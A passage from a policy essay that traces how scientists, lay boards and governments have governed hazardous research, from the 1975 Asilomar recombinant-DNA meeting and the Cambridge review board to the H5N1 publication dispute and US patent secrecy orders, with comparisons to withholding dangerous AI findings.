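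In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

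Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had failed to win that kind of cooperation in 1939. The eleven signers of Berg's letter included leaders of the field, and they were giving up their own experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of those depended on government grants.

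### Who met at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg made the final decision on whom to invite. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning the research, people who could advise on its hazards, and people the session chairs had picked. They did not seek official representatives from governments or scientific agencies.

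The journalists had to promise not to file any stories until the conference ended. They could then describe how the scientists had reached their decision, but the public could not respond before it was made. The organizers taped the discussions for an archive but proposed that nobody be allowed to copy the tapes.

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own. It asked them to continue the pause until the public had a say. Participants in the Asilomar conference received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French scientists there, later regretted the absence of ecologists. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned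 against biological weapons, was also absent.

### How the scientists reached agreement

On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a role. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organizers worked through the night on a statement and presented it the next morning, with a deadline of noon.

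Berg wanted consensus without a vote on every paragraph of the statement. Sydney Brenner, a British-based member of the organizing committee, forced a vote on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority raised their hands in favor. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, who co-invented the technique, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen and Watson, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause.

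The organizers then revised the text using the votes and comments that participants sent in after the conference. Participants had agreed on safety rules but had not discussed how to monitor laboratories' compliance, so the organizers left out a section on monitoring and attached an outline of a possible system to their report.

### The containment rules

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched each experiment's estimated risk to one of four levels of containment:

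| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | The organism could plausibly cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, organisms that grow poorly elsewhere |
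| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated waste, thoroughly tested organisms that cannot spread |

The statement said scientists should put off a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, even if they had the best facilities. It called the risk ratings interim and recommended annual workshops to reassess them, but set no date for the rules to lapse.

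These rules restricted experiments but not publication. A biologist could keep a bacterium behind an air lock and still publish everything she learned from it. An AI's answer can't be both contained and published, because the hazard is the information itself. The closest equivalent to the biologists' pause is an agreement not to ask a model certain questions, like the reported halt to AI research on cryptography in 2026. But while Berg and his co-signers could publish a list of experiments to avoid, a public list of forbidden questions might help a rival work out where to look.

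The graded system is easier to apply to AI. A company could handle mildly sensitive findings under ordinary confidentiality, keep only the most dangerous in a secure facility, and revise each finding's rating as defences improve.

### Did the scientists define the problem too narrowly?

Critics argue that the scientists kept control of the issue by treating it as a matter of laboratory safety. When Berg discussed his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight, mostly about the ethics of engineering human beings. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, according to the journalist John Lear, whom Cobb quotes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, describes the debate moving more broadly from the ethics of altering people to accidental release and regulation.

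The choice of question affected who seemed qualified to answer it. Experts on bacteria are clearly qualified to judge whether a bacterium might escape, but they have no special authority on whether people should redesign living things. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, cites Herbert Gottweis's argument that ranking risks left room for technical criticism while keeping molecular biologists at the centre of regulation.

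In the scientists' defence, they had three and a half days to decide which experiments could resume, and could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering in that time, though they did hold a session on law and ethics. Their rules were not lenient, and officials later concluded that the first federal guidelines based on them had been unnecessarily strict. Even the citizens who reviewed the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said its "philosophical issues" were outside their task.

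This defence is persuasive on ethics, which people could keep debating after the research resumed, but weaker on biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then secretly expanding its weapons programme, and a safety cabinet cannot stop someone from releasing a germ on purpose. A board that judged only the technical danger of an AI finding could make a similar mistake by ignoring who would gain from keeping it secret.

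### The NIH committee

NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines were not law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that federal agencies could enforce them against researchers they funded. Companies without federal funding were exempt, though most chose to comply. The committee advised NIH's director, who made the final decision, so the agency that paid for much of the research also wrote its safety rules.

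A 1972 law generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. Outsiders could therefore follow most of the NIH committee's reasoning as it developed, whereas they could follow the reasoning at Asilomar only after the conference ended. Open meetings suited the NIH committee because it mainly discussed how to work safely. A committee on AI findings would have to meet in private whenever it discussed the findings themselves.

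Most of the committee's early members were biomedical researchers. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary responsible for NIH, ordered the committee to add several people who were not scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and others protested because they feared lay members would not understand the science. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became the committee's chairman. NIH also relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978. The new members didn't bring this about, since scientists had already concluded that many of the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

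The committee's role shrank as other agencies began to regulate biotechnology. The Scientist's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes a panel struggling to keep up with the technology and with its new competitors. The committee had also begun reviewing experiments that put new genes into patients. In the 1990s NIH let several members review some of these trials in writing between meetings (Federal Register, 1996). In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews and replaced it with a panel that advises on new biotechnologies.

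By the time the committee closed, the risks had become more familiar and the Food and Drug Administration was reviewing the same trials, so its closure is not evidence that it had failed. Under the 1972 law on advisory committees, a committee like this one lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. NIH therefore had to decide repeatedly whether it still needed the committee, and kept renewing it for decades.

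### The Cambridge board

In February 1976 Harvard placed a brief notice in a local newspaper about a public meeting on renovating a laboratory. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a weekly paper reported that the university planned to build a P3 facility, meant for moderately risky experiments, and that some Harvard biologists thought it unsafe. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and a frequent opponent of Harvard, called public hearings.

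The city council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a board to advise it on the danger to public health. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of scientists because they disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

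The members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, but some already knew something about the subject. One was a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, and another, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, sympathized with Science for the People.

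The board worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history based on interviews from the period, describes how members cross-examined experts from both sides. The board could ask the safety committees at Harvard and MIT for reports and, if the city manager agreed, hire scientific consultants.

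Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would probably have stopped the research, because nobody could prove that an untested organism was harmless. But in January 1977 its members unanimously recommended allowing P3 work under stricter rules than NIH's.

The council passed an ordinance on 7 February by nine votes to none, and Vellucci voted for it. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to:

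- use specially weakened organisms for P3 experiments;
- test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- monitor workers for escaped organisms and report any unusual illness;
- give a community representative a seat on their safety committee.

The ordinance banned anything riskier than these experiments and created a city committee to inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day, which Harvard could easily afford, but it could also close their laboratories. Unlike NIH's guidelines, the ordinance covered everyone in Cambridge, including private companies.

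### Did lay members change the outcome?

The board kept NIH's decision that the research could proceed. The Harvard Crimson calls the board's conditions only slightly more stringent than NIH's. But the members added a local inspector and a penalty, neither of which scientists had proposed at Asilomar. They also had less to lose from a strict rule than the scientists did. The members wrote in their report that the possible loss of research money or staff was "never an issue in the deliberations".

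They had a larger effect on whether people accepted the decision. The council, which had split 5–4 over the moratorium, was unanimous seven months later. The Harvard Crimson reported that Meselson and the biologist George Wald, who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. *A Controversy On Tape* quotes Rae Goodell's judgement that most people considered the process democratic and the result reasonable. It also warns that Cambridge has since become something of a myth, remembered as the open counterpart to a secretive Asilomar.

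The Boston area's later history suggests that local oversight did not drive research away. Scheffler counts ninety communities there with their own rules by 2024, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Companies came to value the rules because they made opposition from residents more predictable. In 1982, while Biogen was negotiating to expand in Cambridge, one of its technicians poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink. City officials questioned the company, and its president sampled water from nearby sewers. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, so its growth cannot be credited entirely to the rules.

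Cambridge is good evidence against Berg's fear that lay people could not follow the science, but it is only one case, and nobody can rerun it with a board of biologists for comparison. The Cambridge board's members could also discuss all the important evidence with their neighbours, an advantage that a lay board on AI findings would lack.

### Asilomar in 2025 and mirror life

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary. The organizers invited a wider range of people than Berg had, including many early-career researchers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that he doubted a meeting like the original could work again, because very few people could do the research in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. He also thought that researchers should not decide alone.

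Critics outside the meeting agreed with him on that point. CSNN (2025), a Canadian nutrition school, published a warning from campaign groups around the world against letting scientists regulate their own research. The French campaign group Inf'OGM said the participants did not produce a joint statement. The newsletter Biosafety Now, which advocates tighter control of virus research, complained that the participants agreed about the threat from mirror life but not about AI or dangerous pathogens.

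Mirror life does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life generally uses only one of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might not recognize it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a public warning about this danger by 38 scientists. Like Berg, they had to publicize the hazard to ask others to avoid it.

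Their appeal has had wide support. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with the judgement in the title. But scientists may need 10 to 30 years to make such an organism, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), so they give up little today by promising not to build one. Deciding which preliminary experiments to give up is harder, because mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, but some of the work on them also brings a mirror bacterium closer.

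## The bird-flu papers of 2011–2012: a national board and an international panel

In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1, a strain of bird flu, spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the results suggested that the virus might one day cause a human pandemic. Ron Fouchier led the group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. H5N1 rarely infected people, but by early 2012 it had killed 345 of the 584 known to have caught it, according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012).

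The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Over the next few months, an American board and an international panel reviewed the two papers and gave conflicting advice.

### The American board's first advice

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. The secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department that includes NIH, appoints up to 25 voting members. HHS's *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) suggests choosing members for their expertise in fields ranging from virology and plant health to law, intelligence and scientific publishing, and for a "public perspective". All members had to hold security clearances.

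In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. They held the papers back, and in January the researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days.

Twenty-two board members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They thought the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits, and called the dispute "another Asilomar-type moment". They also wrote that such choices should not be "relegated to small segments of government, the scientific community, or society". The signers were themselves a small segment, since all of them worked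 at American institutions and most were life scientists or doctors.

### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to a closed meeting on 16 and 17 February 2012. They came from ten countries, according to the list reprinted by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2012). Six were from the United States, four from the Netherlands and three from Indonesia. The group included both lead researchers, the head of Fouchier's department, an editor from each journal, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the work. Most of the others were virologists or health officials. The public radio station KACU counted one expert on research ethics.

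The participants read the full papers under tight security and heard from the researchers. The group favoured publishing the papers in full, but only after officials had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. WHO set no date for this. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that two participants did not support full publication: Fauci and Paul Keim, the American board's chair. Fauci's position shows that having a stake in the research did not always lead someone to support full publication.

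Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that deciding how much safety is enough is "a values question for society, not a science question for experts". He feared that WHO would try to talk the public out of its concerns after the experts had already decided. Fouchier also thought the group too narrow, and told AFP that the researchers needed to consult other scientists. WHO had asked participants to find a practical solution for the two papers and leave the wider social questions for later meetings. But the decision to publish would settle one of those questions, since nobody could withdraw the details afterwards.

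### The countries that supplied the virus

H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Researchers elsewhere need samples of dangerous flu viruses from countries like Indonesia to track outbreaks and make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending most of its samples, objecting that companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

WHO's member states responded to that complaint in May 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share their viruses and recipients share the resulting benefits. Laboratories that obtain samples through WHO's network must collaborate with scientists in the country of origin and credit them. If research on an Indonesian virus shows which changes make it more dangerous, that knowledge is one of the benefits, and Indonesia has an obvious use for it.

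The countries that supplied the viruses had a weak legal claim to these results because, as WHO acknowledged, the researchers had received their samples before negotiations on the framework began. They had a much stronger claim in fairness, and they could also stop sending samples. In December 2011 WHO warned that the research must not undermine the new framework. Officials from Indonesia and Vietnam then attended the Geneva meeting, while no country that supplied viruses had a seat on the American board.

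A body that withholds AI findings could face similar claims. If a model discovered something dangerous from patient records that a hospital had supplied, the hospital could reasonably ask for more than a notice that the result was secret.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The American board never meant to keep the details from everyone. It wanted health officials and legitimate researchers to receive them privately, and the US government began to design a system for this. The participants in Geneva unanimously concluded that nobody could build one quickly. WHO's report, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprint, gives several reasons:

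- No organization had the authority to decide who qualified or to run the system.
- The people who needed the details worked in many countries, under different laws, and some of them might leak the information.
- The experiments used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed.

The last of these would make even a well-run system fail, because the people most able to misuse the details would also be the most able to reconstruct them. The details were also hard to restrict because every laboratory watching for dangerous changes in the virus has to know what those changes are.

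The board still asked the government to build such a system for future cases. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, also wanted one in place before the next dispute. NIH later acknowledged that building one might not be possible.

### The reversal in March

The American board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. The authors had revised their papers, and members heard a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was changing in nature. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific corrections.

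NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) states the rule the board applied. The rule favours unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. It is clearer than anything the physicists' committee left behind in 1940, although members could still disagree about what counted as a near-term risk.

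The majority thought that the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the research soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help health officials monitor wild viruses, and worried that other countries would cooperate less if they saw the United States as withholding information useful to public health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was immediately usable and its virus probably as harmful as the original strain. In their view, the benefits would come slowly because existing monitoring could not spot a dangerous virus in time.

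The HHS secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted the paper an export licence.

### Was the second review tilted?

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought that officials wanted a way out of the dispute more than a careful assessment, but he did not allege a sinister motive. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the leaked letter. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also reported the charge for *Nature*.

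Osterholm objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody working on the front line to control the virus had spoken. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it left out careless scientists and people who might attack livestock. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a result that was not in his paper, so the board might soon face the same decision again. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

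Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, answered that the board had been considering new versions of the papers and new evidence, not reconsidering its old decision. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that Osterholm had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting but sent no comments, and that he had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself. She also said that an agriculture official and a senior WHO official had covered efforts to control the virus, and that many members had found the briefing thorough.

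Patterson's reply convincingly explains why the board changed its advice. Even Osterholm, who had opposed full publication of both papers in December, voted to publish Kawaoka's. But the reply does not remove the conflict of interest. Under the charter, an NIH employee prepares and approves the board's agendas, and NIH had paid for both studies. The WHO official represented an organization with its own reason to protect virus sharing. A board of independent members judging a company's AI findings would have the same weakness if the company chose the witnesses.

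### Which body had the better claim to decide?

| | American board | WHO meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 signed the January article; 18 voted in March | 22 invited |
| Disciplines | Mainly biology and medicine, with some members from security and law | Mainly influenza research and public health, with two journal editors and one ethicist |
| Countries | One | Ten |
| Stakes in the research | Rules for recusing members, but the funder ran the meetings | Both lead researchers, the funder and both journals took part |
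| Evidence | The original papers in December; revised papers, new data and a classified briefing in March | The full papers, the researchers' presentations and the history of the virus samples |
| Legal power | None | None |

The WHO meeting represented more of the people a pandemic would threaten, but it let researchers help judge their own work. The American board kept the authors out of its vote and had members who understood security, but it advised one government about a worldwide danger. Unlike the Cambridge board, neither included anyone chosen to speak for ordinary people.

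Sandman thought the large number of scientists in the Geneva group and WHO's interest in its virus-sharing agreement had inclined the group towards publication. He may be right, but membership can't be the whole explanation, since the American board also moved towards publication a few weeks later.

Neither body could give the journals orders, but they still waited for months. For part of that time, they had one recommendation to cut material from the papers and another to publish them in full, and no rule determined which should prevail. The American board then reversed its recommendation, which ended the conflict before anyone had to choose. If it hadn't, the journals, one British and one American, might have followed different advice. An AI company with users in many countries could easily be in the same position.

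### A review panel without names

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. A 2017 framework let funding resume, provided that a panel within HHS first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

HHS published neither the names of the panel's members nor its reviews. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved new bird-flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. HHS said the reviews contained confidential information from grant applications. The public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that outsiders could not judge how carefully the government had reached its decisions or tell whether a reviewer had a stake in similar research.

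Confidentiality is a good reason to remove a scientist's unpublished ideas from a review, but a poor one for withholding the whole review. The American board had already published its majority's and minority's reasoning about the same kind of experiment without revealing the dangerous details. The case for hiding reviewers' names is stronger, since people might threaten or lobby them, but the board's members had served under their own names. In January 2026, Congress's auditors at the GAO were still urging HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risk (*High Risk Research*, 2026).

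### American policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

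It bans federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms. It also replaces the 2017 guidance behind the HHS panel. A single new body, which agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish, will review proposals that might fall under the ban. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. These requirements address much of the criticism of the HHS panel.

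The policy calls the new body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the agencies that fund the research will set it up and make the final decisions, and government officials will sit on it. The required fields of expertise include ethics and law enforcement, but the policy reserves no seat for the public or for countries that supply samples. It also sets out no appeal process for scientists whose proposals the body rejects. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the ban, which it thinks will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

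The board that reviewed the bird-flu papers has no role in the new policy. Federal law still requires the board to exist, but NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lists only five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. The charter posted there dates from April 2024 and expires after two years unless the government renews it.

One of the board's last assignments was to recommend ways to limit the risk that AI models and other computational research would help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy's ban doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list. The policy also calls for a group of federal agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The new review body would therefore consider an AI's dangerous answer about a virus only if someone sought federal money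 to test it in a laboratory.

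## Patent secrecy orders and what they cost

The boards that reviewed the bird-flu papers could only advise, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret and prosecute one who disobeys. An inventor who applies for a patent normally describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and gets a temporary monopoly in return. A secrecy order suspends this exchange, so the public does not see the invention and the inventor does not get the patent.

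The US government first issued patent secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in 1940. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the secrets of the Second World War would have come out automatically once the United States made peace with Japan. Congress passed the 1951 Act shortly before then, extending a wartime power into peacetime.

### From application to order

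The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* contains the Act, and USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes how the office applies it:

1. Staff at the patent office screen new applications for subjects that might affect national security.
2. If the Commissioner for Patents thinks publication might be harmful, the office shows the application to the Defense Department or another defence agency. Everyone who reads it signs a dated record.
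3. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order and tell the applicant.
4. Examiners keep working on the application until it is ready to become a patent, then stop.
5. The order lapses after a year unless the agency decides that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without this yearly decision.

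The mildest type of secrecy order lets the owner apply for patents in certain foreign countries, while a stricter type requires the owner to treat the invention like any other classified information.

The third step tests only for harm. The Act does not require the agency to consider who would benefit from the invention, whereas the American board did consider this for the bird-flu papers. Inventors also cannot find out in advance what the screeners are looking for. The latest readable version of their list dates from 1971, and Nestor reports that the government has blacked out almost all of the later ones. The 1971 list included chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators.

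An inventor who breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the patent attorney Steve Hansen in *Your patent sucks* (2026). The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim to compensation.

### Appeals and compensation

An inventor can petition the patent office to lift an order, but the office forwards the petition to a defence agency, which decides. If the petition is denied, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. Nestor points out that inventors have little chance of success because they may not know why the agency objected.

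The patent office expects about five petitions a year to lift a secrecy order and another 20 to loosen one or allow some disclosure, although more than 6,500 orders are in force. Most of those orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who may not want to publish. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) reports that the office received no comments when it invited the public to comment on the procedure.

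Hansen says that inventors cannot ask a court to lift a secrecy order. Nestor thinks that some orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but that inventors would struggle to get a court to hear the argument. The government can plead state secrets while the order is in force, and the inventor may no longer have the right to sue once it ends. The government had to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, but it can impose a secrecy order on an inventor without a judge's approval.

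The Act offers compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can claim it once the patent office confirms that it would otherwise have granted the patent, but the claim goes to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor then has to prove what the invention would have earned, which is difficult when the order has kept it off the market. Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

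### The latest figures

The patent office reports its totals for each financial year, which ends in September. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, Hansen gives the number of orders in force and the number imposed on private inventors. The other two figures for 2025 come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since. They match the change in the total.

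| Financial year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

New secrecy orders are rare. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in the 2025 financial year, or roughly 4,700 for every new order. The number of new orders was unusually large in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of them, but the published figures do not explain the increase.

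Orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, averaged about 16 a year over the period. They are the hardest to justify, because the government neither owns these inventions nor paid for them. But the public at least knows how many orders are issued, whereas the board that reviews software flaws does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret.

### How renewal becomes routine

The agencies rarely lift secrecy orders, even though the one-year limit is, on paper, a strong sunset clause. They lifted 111 orders in the six years to 2025, an average of about 0.3% of the total each year, and none in 2021. At that average rate, lifting the orders now in force would take about 350 years.

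Some secrecy orders have lasted more than half a century. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) mentions two cryptography patent applications that the government ordered secret during the Second World War. They stayed secret until they became patents in 2000. By then, probably few of the people who could have profited from the inventions in the 1940s were still in business.

Many of these secrets may deserve to be kept, since a weapon design can stay sensitive for decades. But the agency that wanted the order also decides whether to renew it, and no outsider checks the decision. Renewal is also the safer choice for the official. In 1945, when wartime orders had no expiry date, one official quoted by Gross wrote of a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave them in place.

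Later that year the government reversed the default by announcing that every order would end on 30 November unless an agency asked within 90 days to keep it. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 of the roughly 11,200 orders the patent office had issued were still in force. Victory was the main reason, but agencies that had rarely lifted orders one at a time gave up thousands when they had to list the ones they wanted to keep.

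### What secrecy cost in the Second World War

That mass release let Gross, an economist at Duke University, measure how much secrecy hindered later invention. During the war, the patent office ordered that about one in every 25 applications be kept secret. Gross identified 8,475 of these in the records of wartime agencies, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He counted how often later patents cited each one to see how much later inventors had built on it.

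Gross compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because reviewers had picked out the most important inventions, so the secret patents eventually received more citations. Most orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years, but one from 1945 only for months. Gross measured the gap between secret patents and ordinary patents of the same type and year, then looked at how it changed over the war. He also compared the secret patents with 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but let through.

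Longer secrecy led to less follow-on invention, at least for companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Relative to ordinary patents, their secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Patents that reviewers had cleared showed no such pattern, so secrecy explains the difference better than sensitive subject matter does. Contractors' patents also showed no effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The loss appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have missed several years of improvements without losing the ideas permanently.

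Gross also found that secrecy changed what companies worked on. A company was 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in the late 1940s for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its wartime applications in that field that the government had made secret. The effect was more than twice as large for small companies, and it lasted until at least 1960. Some of these companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the result, because large companies are better placed to rely on trade secrets and the small ones changed most.

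To study commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one company, and a competitor may have sold something similar in the meantime.

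The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. Gross traced new words from patent titles through other patents and millions of pages of digitized books. Words from the secret patents did not become more common until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime security rules probably helped keep the inventions secret, since the government was also classifying its own research.

### What modern orders cost

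The government no longer lifts its secrecy orders all at once, so a study of recent orders needs a different design. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) starts with 2,121 American-owned patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government kept secret and later released.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers looked at the older, public patents that each secret invention had built on. Suppose a secret radar improves on a published antenna. If the radar had been public, other engineers might have built on both. The researchers counted the new patents that cited the antenna while the radar was secret, and compared that number with the count for a similar antenna whose improvement was published. The two antennas had to belong to the same technical class, date from the same year and have equal numbers of citations before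 the order.

For orders that lasted at least three years, the researchers compared 505 older patents behind secret inventions with 1,244 others. The first group received about 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy, against an average of 3.31, a drop of about 40%. Five years after the secrecy ended, the gap had grown to 45%, so the lost inventions had not simply been delayed. The size of the effect depends on the method. A statistical model designed for counts gave a 29% drop during the secrecy. Comparing the wording of patents instead of citations gave a drop of between a quarter and a half, depending on how similar two patents had to be to count as a match.

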